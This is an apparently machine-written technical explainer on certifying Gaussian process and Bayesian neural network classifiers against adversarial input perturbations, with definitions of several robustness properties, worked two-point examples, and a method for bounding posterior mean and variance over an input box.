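# Probabilistic safety verification for Gaussian processes and neural networks: what can be guaranteed about classification decisions when inputs are manipulated

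## The models, the attacker and the question a certificate answers

Safety verification of a classifier means proving that its decision stays the same under every permitted change to its input. A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or an email, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its builders normally judge it by accuracy, the share of held-back examples it gets right. A certificate is instead a proof about one trained classifier, usually at one input, for a set of changes specified beforehand. The classifier may be probabilistic, with a distribution over all the functions it could have learned from its data, as in Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks. The certificate may also be probabilistic, allowing the decision to fail with some small stated probability.

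### Adversarial examples

Such proofs are needed because of adversarial examples, inputs deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies them. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021) credit a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues with making adversarial examples widely known by fooling deep neural networks with changes to images that no person would notice. *How Wrong Am I?* (2017), a study of attacks on Gaussian processes, defines an adversarial example using the smallest change δ to an input x for which F(x + δ) differs from F(x), where F is the classifier.

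Verification mostly fixes the size of the change first instead. The perturbation set T contains every input that the attacker may substitute for the test point x*. T is usually a box centered at x* with the same half-width γ along every coordinate. An adversarial example is any point in T that the classifier assigns to a different class from x*. Both definitions compare the classifier's decisions at different inputs without using the true class. A model that misclassifies x* and assigns the same wrong class throughout T therefore has no adversarial examples there and can receive a valid certificate.

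Test accuracy has almost no bearing on whether T contains a bad point, because it is an average over inputs that turned up by chance, whereas an attacker chooses the input and needs only one bad point. If the attacker can move each pixel of a 28 by 28 grey image one shade up, one shade down, or not at all, there are up to 3⁷⁸⁴ (about 10³⁷⁴) possible images around a single test image, and the test set normally contains only one of them. An attack algorithm can prove that an adversarial example exists by finding one, but a failed attack doesn't prove that there are none, because the search may have been poor.

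### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. The usual textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), defines it in the chapter *Regression* as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. Here the random variables are the values f(x) of an unknown function, one for each possible input x.

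Two ingredients fix a GP completely. One is the mean function, which people usually set to zero before they see any data. The other is the kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). A common choice, the squared exponential kernel, is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2).

It is close to one when the two inputs are close together and falls towards zero as they move apart, so nearby inputs get similar values. This function largely determines a GP's predictions for inputs outside its training data.

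Training means conditioning on data. Suppose there are n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ with observed values y, and each observation carries Gaussian noise of variance σ². Let K be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and kₓ the row of kernel values between a new input x and each training input. The distribution after training, the posterior, is again a GP, and Rasmussen (2023), in *Gaussian Processes*, gives its mean and variance. With a prior mean of zero they are

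posterior mean at x = kₓ t = t₁k(x, x₁) + … + tₙk(x, xₙ),

posterior variance at x = k(x, x) − kₓ S kₓᵀ,

where S = (K + σ²I)⁻¹, I is the identity matrix and t = Sy. The mean is a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each training input, and t holds the weights. The variance begins at its prior value k(x, x) and drops by an amount that depends on how near x lies to the training inputs. The labels y don't appear in it at all.

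This example is small enough to work out by hand. The model has two training inputs, −1 and +1, with labels −1 and +1, the kernel above, and noise variance 0.1. The test point, x* = 1, equals the second training input.

The covariance between the two training inputs is exp(−2) = 0.135, so K + 0.1I has 1.1 on the diagonal and 0.135 off it. Since the labels are equal and opposite, the weights are too, and we can write them as (−t, t). The two equations in (K + 0.1I)(−t, t)ᵀ = y then reduce to (1.1 − 0.135)t = 1, which gives t = 1.037. The posterior mean at x* is 1.037 × (1 − 0.135) = 0.896, slightly below the label because the model treats part of the observation as noise.

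For the variance, S has 0.923 on the diagonal and −0.114 off it, and the row of kernel values at x* is (0.135, 1). The product kₓ S kₓᵀ is 0.909, which leaves a posterior variance of 1 − 0.909 = 0.091. The variance is larger away from the training inputs. At x = 0, midway between them, the mean is 0 and the variance is 0.404. At x = 3, the mean falls to 0.14 and the variance rises to 0.98, close to the prior variance of 1.

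### From a real number to a class

A GP's value can be any real number, so classification treats f as a latent (unobserved) function and uses a link function to map its values to probabilities between 0 and 1. With two classes, the usual links are the logistic, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), and the probit, Φ(f), which is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below f. With more than two classes, each class gets its own latent function, and the softmax link computes a class's probability by dividing the exponential of its latent value by the sum of the exponentials of all the latent values.

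The logistic and probit functions are similar near zero but differ in the tails, as Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008) point out in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*. The logarithm of the logistic falls off linearly and that of the probit quadratically, so a training point far on the wrong side of the boundary has more influence on a probit model.

The class probability at an input is the average of the link function over the posterior for f at that input. If that posterior is Gaussian with mean μ and variance v, the average for the probit link has the closed form Φ(μ/√(1 + v)). At x* = 1 in the example, this is Φ(0.858), or 0.805. Applying the link to the mean alone would give 0.815. The average is closer to one half because it accounts for uncertainty about f. The classifier outputs the class with the highest average probability.

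In classification, the posterior for f is no longer Gaussian. Bayes' rule multiplies the Gaussian prior by the likelihood, the probability of the observed labels given f, which is here a product of link functions. A label of +1 makes strongly negative values of f implausible but barely distinguishes among large positive ones, so the posterior is skewed.

For the probit link, the exact form of the posterior is known. *Conjugate Bayes for probit regression via unified skew-normal distributions* (2018) proves that a Gaussian prior on the coefficients of a probit regression leads to a unified skew-normal posterior, a family that includes the Gaussian and also allows skew. *Skew Gaussian Processes for Classification* (2020) extends the result to distributions on functions. But predictions from the exact posterior need Gaussian integrals whose dimension grows with the number of training points,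 so most practitioners approximate it with a Gaussian. Two ways of choosing that Gaussian matter here.

Williams and Barber (1998) applied the Laplace approximation to this problem in *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes*. The approximation uses Newton's method to find the peak of the exact posterior, centres the Gaussian there and matches the curvature of the log posterior at that point. It uses no information about the posterior away from the peak.

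Expectation propagation (EP) approximates the likelihood one training point at a time. It first replaces each point's link function with a Gaussian. Then it swaps one Gaussian for the true link function, computes the resulting mean and variance, and adjusts the Gaussian to reproduce them. It repeats this for all the training points until the Gaussians stop changing. Nickisch and Rasmussen knew of no proof that EP always converges for links of this kind, but it always did in their experiments.

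On the evidence, EP approximates the posterior much better than Laplace. Nickisch and Rasmussen tried several methods on a two-point problem much like the example above, but with a steeper link. They measured how far each Gaussian lay from the exact posterior by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide. The divergence was 0.557 for Laplace and 0.118 for EP, which matched the best possible Gaussian to three decimals. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification*, had already found EP superior to Laplace and surprisingly close to long sampling runs. Laplace is less accurate because it places its Gaussian at the posterior's peak, which can lie well away from the mean when the distribution is lopsided.

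Patanè and colleagues observe that both methods lead to the same formulas for the posterior mean and variance as regression does, with different values in S and t. A verification procedure that bounds those formulas over T therefore works for either method.

The example treats the labels −1 and +1 as real-valued observations and runs ordinary regression, using the regression posterior in place of a Laplace or EP posterior. Nickisch and Rasmussen include this method under the name label regression and call it a heuristic. Laplace's method on the same two points, with a probit link, gives weights of ±0.531, a mean of 0.459 and a variance of 0.653 at x*, and so a class probability of 0.639. The exact integrals are easy with only two training points, and they give 0.652. Label regression gives 0.805, which is much too confident, largely because a noise variance of 0.1 amounts to treating each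 label as a precise measurement of f. (Nickisch and Rasmussen picked noise variances between 0.25 and 4.) The decisions are the same in all three versions, since each is symmetric about zero and switches class there, but the probabilities differ. Readers of a certificate should therefore check which posterior it is about, because a proof about an approximate posterior applies to the classifier that actually runs and guarantees nothing about the exact one.

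### Bayesian neural networks

A neural network passes its input through layers, each of which takes weighted sums and applies a simple non-linear function to them. Ordinary training produces one set of weights, whereas a Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights. This distribution is called the prior before training and the posterior once Bayes' rule has combined the prior with the data. A BNN classifies an input by averaging the class probabilities of networks drawn from the posterior. Each draw of weights defines a function, so a BNN, like a GP, is a distribution over functions, and much the same guarantees make sense for it. However, BNNs lack the convenient formulas available for GPs. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, note that the posterior of a BNN is generally intractable,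 so in practice it too is an approximation, over a space that may have millions of dimensions. Very wide networks behave like GPs, which provides one way to extend guarantees from GPs to BNNs.

### The attacker and the question

The attacker can only replace x* with another point of T. The replacement can be any point in T, and it needn't look natural or follow any distribution.

The attacker also knows the model completely, including the kernel, the training data and the weights t, and has unlimited time to compute. This assumption doesn't make the verifier's task harder, because a proof about every point of T covers whichever point an attacker chooses, however much the attacker knows. The proof also stays valid if the model leaks.

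The attacker can't change the training data. Cardelli and colleagues mention manipulation of both training and test samples as known weaknesses of machine learning, but the certificates here deal only with test samples. Corrupted training data would change S and t, and with them every number that a certificate depends on. The attacker is also limited to inputs in T. A box around an image's pixel values contains slightly brighter and noisier versions of the image. It probably doesn't contain the same image rotated by ten degrees, in which case a proof about the box doesn't cover the rotation.

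For the two-point model, the answer follows directly from the posterior mean, 1.037 × (k(x, 1) − k(x, −1)), which is positive exactly when x is above zero, and therefore nearer to +1 than to −1. T is the interval from 1 − γ to 1 + γ, so no adversarial example exists as long as γ is below 1. At γ = 1 the attacker can reach x = 0, where both classes have probability one half, and with any larger γ the attack succeeds. The model is therefore a useful check on any general method. Certifying γ = 1.1 would show that the method is wrong, while failing to certify γ = 0.2 would show that it is weak.

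Verification requires the prediction range, which is the lowest and highest class probability anywhere in T. With hundreds of input dimensions and thousands of training points, this range cannot be found by inspection. Finding it exactly is a non-linear optimisation problem over all of T, and Patanè and colleagues note that no general method solves such problems. They instead compute a lower bound that is provably no higher than the true minimum and an upper bound that is provably no lower than the true maximum. In a two-class problem, if the lower bound on the probability of the class chosen at x* is above one half, no point in T can change the decision, and showing this does not require finding the worst point or its exact probability.

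## Choosing which property to certify

A bound on the prediction range shows whether any point of T changes the averaged decision. This is the right property to certify if the deployed system averages over its posterior and an attacker picks the input. Systems that run a single function drawn from the posterior, or that face sensor noise but no attacker, need a different property certified. The candidate properties differ mainly in what is random, which can be the function, the input, or the sample the verifier drew.

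Below, we assume two classes unless otherwise stated. The latent function f is drawn from the posterior, and the model assigns x* to the class that corresponds to positive values of f.

### Random functions

The simplest guarantee treats each input separately. Pointwise confidence at level 1 − ε means that

P(f(x) > 0) ≥ 1 − ε for each x in T.

In the two-point model with γ = 0.2, the least certain input is x = 0.8, where the posterior mean is 0.811 and the variance is 0.121. A drawn function is positive there with probability 0.990, so the model has 99% pointwise confidence at every input in the interval. The share of drawn functions that are positive on the whole interval can still be below 99%, because different functions can fail at different inputs.

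Cardelli and colleagues use ten points to show how far the joint probability of safety can fall below the pointwise probability. The values at the points are independent and each is safe with probability 0.85, so all ten are safe together with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.197. If the ten values always rose and fell together, the joint probability would be 0.85. If the failures overlapped as little as possible, it would be zero, because the ten failure probabilities sum to 1.5, which is enough for every draw to contain at least one failure. A GP's kernel usually makes neighbouring values strongly correlated, which raises the joint probability on a small box, but the pointwise probabilities alone don't determine by how much.

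Probabilistic safety therefore asks about all of T at once. Cardelli and colleagues define it through the probability of failure,

φ₁ = P(some x in T has f(x*) − f(x) > δ),

where δ is the largest drop in output that the user will tolerate. The model is safe with probability 1 − ε if φ₁ ≤ ε. With several outputs, they apply this to one output at a time. The definition ignores rises, which suits a classifier, because only a drop in the latent value of the chosen class threatens that class. Where a rise would also do harm, as in a model that predicts a drug dose, they offer probabilistic invariance:

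φ₂ = P(some x in T has ‖f(x) − f(x*)‖ > δ) ≤ ε.

For the usual norms, invariance implies safety at the same δ and ε, because if one output drops by more than δ, the whole output vector also changes by more than δ.

Both definitions measure change from x*, and neither mentions the class. A drawn function that is negative throughout T counts as perfectly safe if it never moves more than δ from its value at x*. To get a statement about the class, note that a function stays positive on T if it is above δ at x* and never drops by more than δ. So

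P(f > 0 on all of T) ≥ 1 − P(f(x*) ≤ δ) − φ₁.

In the two-point model, f(x*) has mean 0.896 and variance 0.091, so it falls at or below δ = 0.5 with probability 0.094. A proof that φ₁ is at most 0.05 would show that at least 85% of drawn functions are positive on all of T. A smaller δ lowers the probability that f(x*) ≤ δ but raises φ₁. Verifiers usually compute only an upper bound on φ₁, because the exact distribution of a GP's largest value over a set is known only in a few special cases.

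### The averaged decision

Decision robustness, which Patanè and colleagues call adversarial robustness, requires that

the class with the highest averaged probability at x is the same as at x*, for every x in T.

This statement is deterministic because it averages over the uncertainty about f. The property either holds or fails, so a certificate for it has no ε. Patanè and colleagues also define a regression version, which ignores the posterior variance and requires only that the posterior mean move by at most δ anywhere in T.

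For a GP with two classes and a Gaussian posterior, probabilistic safety implies decision robustness if the safety probability is above one half. Suppose a drawn function is positive on all of T with probability above one half, and take any x in T. Every function that is positive on all of T is positive at x, so P(f(x) > 0) is also above one half. Since f(x) is Gaussian with some mean μ and variance v, that probability equals Φ(μ/√v), which exceeds one half only if μ is positive. (If v is zero, f(x) always equals μ, so μ must be positive.) With the probit link, the averaged class probability is Φ(μ/√(1 + v)), which is above one half whenever μ is positive. The same holds for the logistic link, which is also symmetric about zero. Since x was arbitrary, the averaged decision is the same everywhere in T.

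A proof that 51% of functions are positive on all of T is a complete guarantee for a system that averages the functions, but if a system runs one drawn function, there is still a 49% chance that this function is not positive somewhere in T.

The converse fails in the two-point model. With γ = 0.9, T runs from 0.1 to 1.9 and the posterior mean is positive throughout, so the averaged decision is robust. A drawn function is positive at 0.1 with probability 0.579 and at 1.9 with probability 0.810, but the two values have a correlation of −0.37, and both are positive with probability only 0.431. Fewer than half of the drawn functions can therefore be positive on all of T. The ten independent points are a more extreme case if their values are Gaussian, because the averaged decision is safe at all ten although about 80% of drawn functions fail at one or more of them.

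The proof relies on a Gaussian's mean equalling its median, so the result may not hold for models with non-Gaussian outputs. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) defines both properties for BNNs, whose outputs needn't be Gaussian. In such a model, 60% of the drawn networks might give class A a probability of 0.55 on all of T, while the other 40% give it 0.9 at x* and 0.1 at some other point of T. The averaged probability of A is then 0.69 at x* and 0.37 at the other point, so the averaged decision changes even though most networks never change theirs. A weaker rule still holds for BNNs. If a share p of the networks gives A a probability of at least c on all of T, the average is at least pc, and the decision is robust when pc exceeds one half. To certify the averaged decision from sampled networks, a verifier therefore has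 to bound their class probabilities, because counting their votes isn't enough.

With three classes, the argument fails even for a GP. Patanè and colleagues warn that the averaged decision can differ from the most likely class because it is affected by variance. Suppose classes A and C have almost the same latent value, with A's always slightly higher. This shared value has mean 1 and variance 100, while B's value is fixed at 0. A is the top class in 54% of draws, but it splits the probability almost equally with C. A therefore averages about 0.28 and B about 0.43, so the averaged predictor chooses B.

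### Random inputs

Probabilistic robustness leaves the classifier fixed and makes the input random. If x′ comes from a stated noise distribution on T, the property is

P(the decision at x′ is the decision at x*) ≥ 1 − ρ,

where ρ is the share of failures that the user accepts. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, reads the probability as a long-run frequency, the proportion of perturbations that would leave the decision alone in an endless series of independent ones. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, treat a general version in which a network's output must land in a specified set with probability at least η.

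It can be reasonable to certify only a probabilistic property. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that practical networks are unlikely to satisfy worst-case definitions and that real inputs mostly come from non-adversarial distributions. A failed worst-case proof is also uninformative, whereas the probability of a violation still indicates how robust a network is when the worst-case property is false, as Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018) point out in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. Worst-case training can also reduce accuracy, so *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes robustness to most perturbations as a compromise between average-case and worst-case training.

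None of this helps against someone who chooses the input, because they need only one point in T where the decision changes, however small a fraction of T such points make up. If γ = 1.002 in the two-point model, T runs from −0.002 to 2.002. Uniform noise lands below zero, where the decision changes, with probability 0.002/2.004, or about 0.1%. The model is therefore 99.9% robust to this noise, but an attacker who submits −0.002 succeeds every time.

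In high dimensions, the inputs that change the decision can fill a tiny part of the allowed region and still be very easy for an attacker to reach. Suppose a linear classifier's score is the sum of the 784 pixel values in a 28 by 28 image, minus a constant. An attacker who lowers every pixel by γ lowers the score by 784γ. Independent uniform noise between −γ and γ on each pixel mostly cancels out, and the standard deviation of its effect on the score is only γ√(784/3), about 16γ. If the image scores 50γ above the decision boundary, noise changes the decision roughly once in a thousand tries, while the attacker can change it using about a fifteenth of the permitted change per pixel.

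*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reports the same effect for a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, which tolerated random noise at least 15 times larger than the smallest adversarial change. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) describes an adversarial perturbation as the shortest route to the decision boundary, and random noise as movement in a direction chosen in advance. In many dimensions, nearly all directions run almost parallel to a flat boundary, so random noise usually has to be much larger to cross it.

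Trained image networks behave this way too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared training methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One network, trained on images with uniform noise, kept the correct class for 99.12% of random perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel value. Under AutoAttack, an ensemble of strong attacks, its accuracy was 0.0%. Another network with the same architecture, trained on adversarial examples, scored 99.63% on the noise and 46.34% under AutoAttack. Half a percentage point on one measure went with 46 points on the other, so a high noise score says almost nothing about attacks. (Adversarial training also cut accuracy on unaltered images from 94.17% to 83.83%.)

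The converse does hold. If no point of T changes the decision, no noise distribution on T can change it either. Cardelli and colleagues similarly note that probabilistic safety remains a sound guarantee when the inputs have a distribution, because a function that behaves acceptably on all of T does so at any input drawn from T.

A probabilistic robustness figure also means little without the distribution of perturbations behind it. Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained network at a radius of 0.08, and it kept the correct class for 76.2% of perturbations under uniform noise but only 61.0% under Laplace noise. Someone certifying a camera would need to know which distribution, if either, resembles that camera's noise.

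### Random samples

A verifier who can't compute one of these probabilities can estimate it by sampling, and then the certificate itself may be wrong. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, require an estimate p̂ of the true probability p to satisfy

P(|p̂ − p| > θ) ≤ α.

A sampled estimate is within θ of the true value with probability at least 1 − α over the verifier's own draws. The Chernoff bound guarantees this once the number of independent draws exceeds ln(2/α)/(2θ²). With θ and α both at 0.01, that means 26,492 draws. For probabilistic robustness, each draw requires one run of the classifier, but for probabilistic safety, each draw is a network that the verifier must check on all of T, which takes a lot of computation.

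Wicker and colleagues object that such statistical bounds may not be enough for safety-critical use, and they compute bounds that hold with certainty for the posterior they are given. The objection has some force, but lowering α from one in a hundred to one in a million takes only 2.7 times as many draws. Making θ ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many, so precision is harder to get by sampling, especially when failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that noise changes a decision at most 0.1% of the time, a verifier needs 2,995 noisy inputs in a row without a failure. Zhang and colleagues used 100 per image, and 100 without a failure shows, at the same confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3%. They report that 94.9% of images kept their class under at least 99% of perturbations, for the network trained on uniform noise. This is a reasonable estimate for comparing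 networks, but it can't certify any one image.

Like a failed attack, sampled inputs can't establish decision robustness, however many the verifier tries.

### The same names for different properties

Researchers use these names inconsistently. Wicker et al. define "probabilistic robustness" as the probability that a network drawn from the posterior behaves acceptably on all of T. Mangal et al., Zhao, and Zhang et al. use the same phrase for random inputs. Below, probabilistic robustness refers to random inputs and probabilistic safety to random functions.

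The 2019 paper by Cardelli and colleagues also uses "probabilistic robustness" for random networks, and defines two versions. The first concerns whether the class probabilities change by more than δ anywhere in T. The second concerns whether a class label drawn at random from those probabilities changes, so it includes noise in the labels as well as uncertainty about the weights. A network that gives two classes equal probability throughout T passes the first version and is likely to fail the second. Papers also differ in whether smaller or larger values are better, since φ₁ should be small and the corresponding quantity in Wicker and colleagues should be large. It is safest to ignore the name and check what is drawn at random in the formula and where "for all x in T" appears.

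### Matching the property to the deployment

With random functions, the position of "for all x in T" in the guarantee reflects whether the attacker chooses an input before or after the function is drawn. If a system draws one function and keeps it, an attacker has time to study that function and search T for its weak point. Probabilistic safety covers this case because it requires the drawn function to be acceptable at every input in T. If the system draws a fresh function for each query, the attacker must choose an input before the draw, and pointwise confidence is the relevant property. However, this protection weakens quickly with repeated attempts. At 85% pointwise confidence, an attacker who tries ten times against independent draws succeeds at least once with probability up to 0.803.

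Sources disagree about whether robustness to random inputs is enough for safety. Zhao associates worst-case robustness with security, and probabilistic robustness with safety and reliability, where it is enough to keep risk below an acceptable threshold. Cardelli and colleagues wrote in 2019 that safety-critical applications typically require worst-case analysis, partly because adversarial examples often fill a negligible part of the input space. Zhao's position seems right when nobody is selecting the inputs and someone has measured the noise. Even then, the threshold needs care, because a camera system that classifies 30 frames a second makes 108,000 decisions an hour, and at 99.9% robustness about 108 of them would be wrong.

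| Deployment | Property that suits it | What is random | What the certificate states |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed averaged predictor | Decision robustness | Nothing | No input in T changes the decision |
| One sampled model, kept in service | Probabilistic safety, or invariance if rises in the output also matter | The function | A drawn function is acceptable on all of T with probability at least 1 − ε |
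| A fresh sampled model for each query | Pointwise confidence | The function, at one input at a time | Any single query fails with probability at most ε |
| Natural noise with a known distribution | Probabilistic robustness | The input | Noise changes the decision with probability at most ρ |
| A deliberate attacker | Decision robustness for an averaged predictor, probabilistic safety for a sampled model that stays in service | Nothing, or the function | The guarantee covers every input in T, including the worst |
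| Any of these probabilities, if the verifier can only sample | The same property with a statistical confidence statement | The verifier's sample as well | The estimate is within θ of the true probability, except with probability α |

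## Bounding a Gaussian process's mean and variance over a set of inputs

The averaged class probability at an input depends only on the posterior mean and variance there, so a verifier can bound the prediction range by finding the lowest and highest values of each within T. Bounding probabilistic safety requires the same kind of information.

The exact ranges are hard to find, partly because the mean may have many local minima in T. Cardelli and colleagues avoided this problem in 2018 by bounding the kernel above and below with simpler functions and using these bounds in the formulas for the mean and variance. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (Blaas, Patane and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to classifiers with a squared exponential kernel, and Patanè and colleagues extended it to most kernels in common use. The extended method, described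 below, assumes that T is a box, but a verifier can cover any other bounded set with boxes and take the worst result.

### Splitting the kernel in two

The method starts by writing the kernel as

k(x, x′) = ψ(φ(x, x′)).

The inner function φ compares the two inputs one coordinate at a time and adds up the results. The outer function ψ turns that single number into a covariance. For the squared exponential kernel, φ is a weighted squared distance and ψ is a decaying exponential. In the two-point model, φ(x, x′) = (x − x′)²/2 and ψ(φ) = exp(−φ). (This φ is unrelated to the failure probabilities φ₁ and φ₂ of the previous section.)

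Both functions must be continuously differentiable, and ψ may have only finitely many inflection points, where it switches between curving upwards and curving downwards. The method also needs a function U that bounds weighted sums of φ. For any coefficients c₁, …, cₙ, it must satisfy

U(c₁, …, cₙ) ≥ c₁φ(x, x₁) + … + cₙφ(x, xₙ) for every x in T.

This is easy to arrange because φ is separable by coordinate. With the squared exponential kernel, each φ(x, xᵢ) is a sum of parabolas, one per coordinate. Adding parabolas in the same coordinate gives another parabola, so a weighted sum over a thousand training points in ten dimensions reduces to ten parabolas. The coordinates of a box vary independently, so U can find the exact maximum of the sum by maximising each parabola separately and adding the results. Each parabola's maximum is at one of the two ends of its interval or at the turning point,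 if that lies inside.

### Enclosing the kernel between two lines

For a training input xᵢ, let l and u be the lowest and highest values of φ(x, xᵢ) on T. The function U gives both, since u is the maximum of φ and −l is the maximum of −φ. The remaining step is to enclose the one-dimensional curve ψ between two straight lines on the interval from l to u.

If ψ is convex there (curves upwards), the chord joining its two endpoints lies above it and any tangent lies below it. Patanè and colleagues use the tangent at the interval's midpoint. If ψ is concave, the chord lies below it and the tangent above. If ψ has an inflection point inside the interval, the verifier finds a lower line for each piece and then combines them. One safe way is to extend each line across the whole interval, take the lowest value among them at l and at u, and draw a line through those two values. This line is below all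 the others, and so below ψ. Patanè and colleagues use a slightly tighter construction for a single inflection point. The exponential function is convex everywhere, so the squared exponential kernel never needs this step.

The result is a pair of lines for each training input:

a + bφ(x, xᵢ) ≤ k(x, xᵢ) ≤ A + Bφ(x, xᵢ) for every x in T,

with different values of a, b, A and B for each i. These bounds are straight lines in φ but they are still curves in x, which makes them tighter than straight lines in x would usually be.

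### The mean

The posterior mean is t₁k(x, x₁) + … + tₙk(x, xₙ). To bound it from below, each term needs a lower bound. If tᵢ is positive, multiplying the kernel's lower line by tᵢ gives one. If tᵢ is negative, multiplication reverses the inequality, so the verifier must use the upper line. Write

αᵢ = tᵢa and βᵢ = tᵢb if tᵢ ≥ 0,
αᵢ = tᵢA and βᵢ = tᵢB if tᵢ < 0.

Then tᵢk(x, xᵢ) ≥ αᵢ + βᵢφ(x, xᵢ) in either case. Adding up the terms gives

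mean at x ≥ (α₁ + … + αₙ) + (β₁φ(x, x₁) + … + βₙφ(x, xₙ)).

The only part that still depends on x is a weighted sum of φ. Its minimum is minus the maximum of the same sum with all the signs reversed, and U bounds that maximum. So everywhere in T,

mean ≥ α₁ + … + αₙ − U(−β₁, …, −βₙ).

An upper bound follows in the same way, with the two lines exchanged.

Take the two-point model with T = [0.5, 1.5]. The training input +1 has weight 1.037, so it needs a lower line. Over T, φ(x, 1) runs from 0 to 0.125, and the tangent at 0.0625 gives

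k(x, 1) ≥ 0.9981 − 0.9394φ(x, 1).

The training input −1 has weight −1.037 and needs an upper line. Here φ(x, −1) runs from 1.125 to 3.125, and the chord gives

k(x, −1) ≤ 0.4826 − 0.1404φ(x, −1).

Multiplying by the weights and adding,

mean ≥ 0.5345 − 0.9738φ(x, 1) + 0.1455φ(x, −1).

The right-hand side is a downward-opening parabola in x, so its minimum over T is at one end of T. It equals 0.576 at x = 0.5 and 0.867 at x = 1.5, so the bound is 0.576. The true minimum is 0.578, also at x = 0.5. The chord is exact at that input, so the 0.002 gap comes entirely from the tangent. Since the bound is positive, no input in T changes the class.

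A simpler method would bound each kernel value separately and add up the worst cases. For this minimum it does slightly better, giving exactly 0.578, because x = 0.5 is the worst input for both terms. For the maximum it does much worse, giving 0.991, because it combines k(x, 1) = 1, at x = 1, with k(x, −1) = 0.044, at x = 1.5. The true maximum is 0.924, near x = 1.2. The method with lines gives 0.933, because it evaluates both terms at the same x until the last step. With hundreds of training points of mixed sign, the worst inputs for different terms will rarely coincide, so the simpler method will usually give looser bounds.

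The published formulas contain errors, so they need checking before implementation. The 2021 preprint by Patanè and colleagues has sign errors in the mean bound and in the constraints for the variance, and their 2022 journal version corrects the mean bound. Both versions omit the factor tᵢ from the definition of αᵢ and βᵢ, although a lemma in the appendix includes it. Without that factor, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.925 in the example, which is invalid because it is far above the true minimum. Both versions also compute the tangent's intercept from the value of ψ at l instead of at the midpoint, which places part of the line above the curve when ψ is convex.

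### An upper bound on the variance

The posterior variance is k(x, x) − kₓSkₓᵀ. For stationary kernels, which depend only on the difference between their two inputs, k(x, x) is constant. For other kernels, the verifier replaces it with its maximum or minimum over T. An upper bound on the variance then requires a lower bound on the quadratic form kₓSkₓᵀ.

S is positive semi-definite, which makes rSrᵀ a convex function of the vector r. Minimising it would be routine if r could vary freely, but r must equal the row of kernel values kₓ for some x in T, and those rows form a curved set. Patanè and colleagues replace that set with a larger one that has flat sides. They treat r as a vector of new variables and require only that

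a + bφᵢ ≤ rᵢ ≤ A + Bφᵢ,

where φᵢ is another new variable, standing for φ(x, xᵢ). They split φᵢ into one part per coordinate, and enclose each part between two lines in that coordinate of x, again with a chord and a tangent. All the constraints are now linear. Minimising rSrᵀ under them is a convex quadratic programme, a standard problem in which any local minimum is also the global one. The larger set contains every true row of kernel values, so the minimum over it can't exceed the true minimum, and subtracting it from k(x, x) gives a sound upper bound on the variance.

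In the example, the constraints allow k(x, 1) to range from 0.881 to 1 and k(x, −1) from 0 to 0.342. The programme's solution is 0.881 and 0.108, which gives a quadratic form of 0.705 and an upper bound of 0.295 on the variance. The true maximum is 0.288, at x = 1.5. No input produces both values in the solution, because k(x, 1) is close to 0.881 only near the ends of T, while k(x, −1) is 0.108 at about x = 1.11.

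Numerical solvers introduce a further small error. They stop at a nearly optimal point, where the quadratic form is slightly above its minimum, so the resulting upper bound on the variance can be slightly too low to be sound. Most solvers also report a dual value, which approaches the minimum from below. Using this value instead avoids the problem if the dual solution satisfies its constraints exactly.

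### A lower bound on the variance

A lower bound on the variance requires the maximum of rSrᵀ, or equivalently the minimum of −rSrᵀ, which is concave. A concave function can have local minima at many corners of the feasible set, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Patanè and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. They therefore bound the minimum using a procedure that Rosen and Pardalos published in 1986.

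The procedure first rotates the variables. S is symmetric, so it has n perpendicular eigenvectors, and along these directions the quadratic form splits into a sum of separate squares,

rSrᵀ = λ₁s₁² + … + λₙsₙ²,

where sᵢ is the component of r along the i-th eigenvector and λᵢ is the corresponding eigenvalue. The verifier then finds the lowest and highest possible value of each sᵢ. Each of these 2n problems is a linear programme, in which both the objective and the constraints are linear. On the resulting range, −λᵢsᵢ² is a one-dimensional concave curve, so its chord lies below it. Replacing every curve with its chord leaves one more linear programme, for a total of 2n + 1. Adding its minimum to k(x, x) gives a sound lower bound on the variance.

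For two training points, that makes five linear programmes. The eigenvectors point along the sum and the difference of the two kernel values, and the eigenvalues are 0.809 and 1.037. The final programme gives a lower bound of 0.025, while the true minimum is 0.091, close to x = 1. About two-thirds of the gap comes from the enclosing lines, which allow k(x, 1) = 1 and k(x, −1) = 0.342 at the same time. Solving the concave problem exactly within those lines would give 0.047, and the chords account for the rest of the gap. On wider sets, the bound can be useless. With T = [0, 2], it is negative, and the verifier can do better by using zero, since a variance can't be negative.

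### Which kernels the method covers

The mean and variance bounds depend on the kernel only through φ, ψ and U, so extending them to a new kernel means finding these three functions. Patanè and colleagues find them for the following kernel families.

| Kernel | φ | ψ | Is U the exact maximum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | Weighted squared distance | Decaying exponential | Yes |
| Rational quadratic | Weighted squared distance | Negative power of a constant plus a multiple of φ | Yes |
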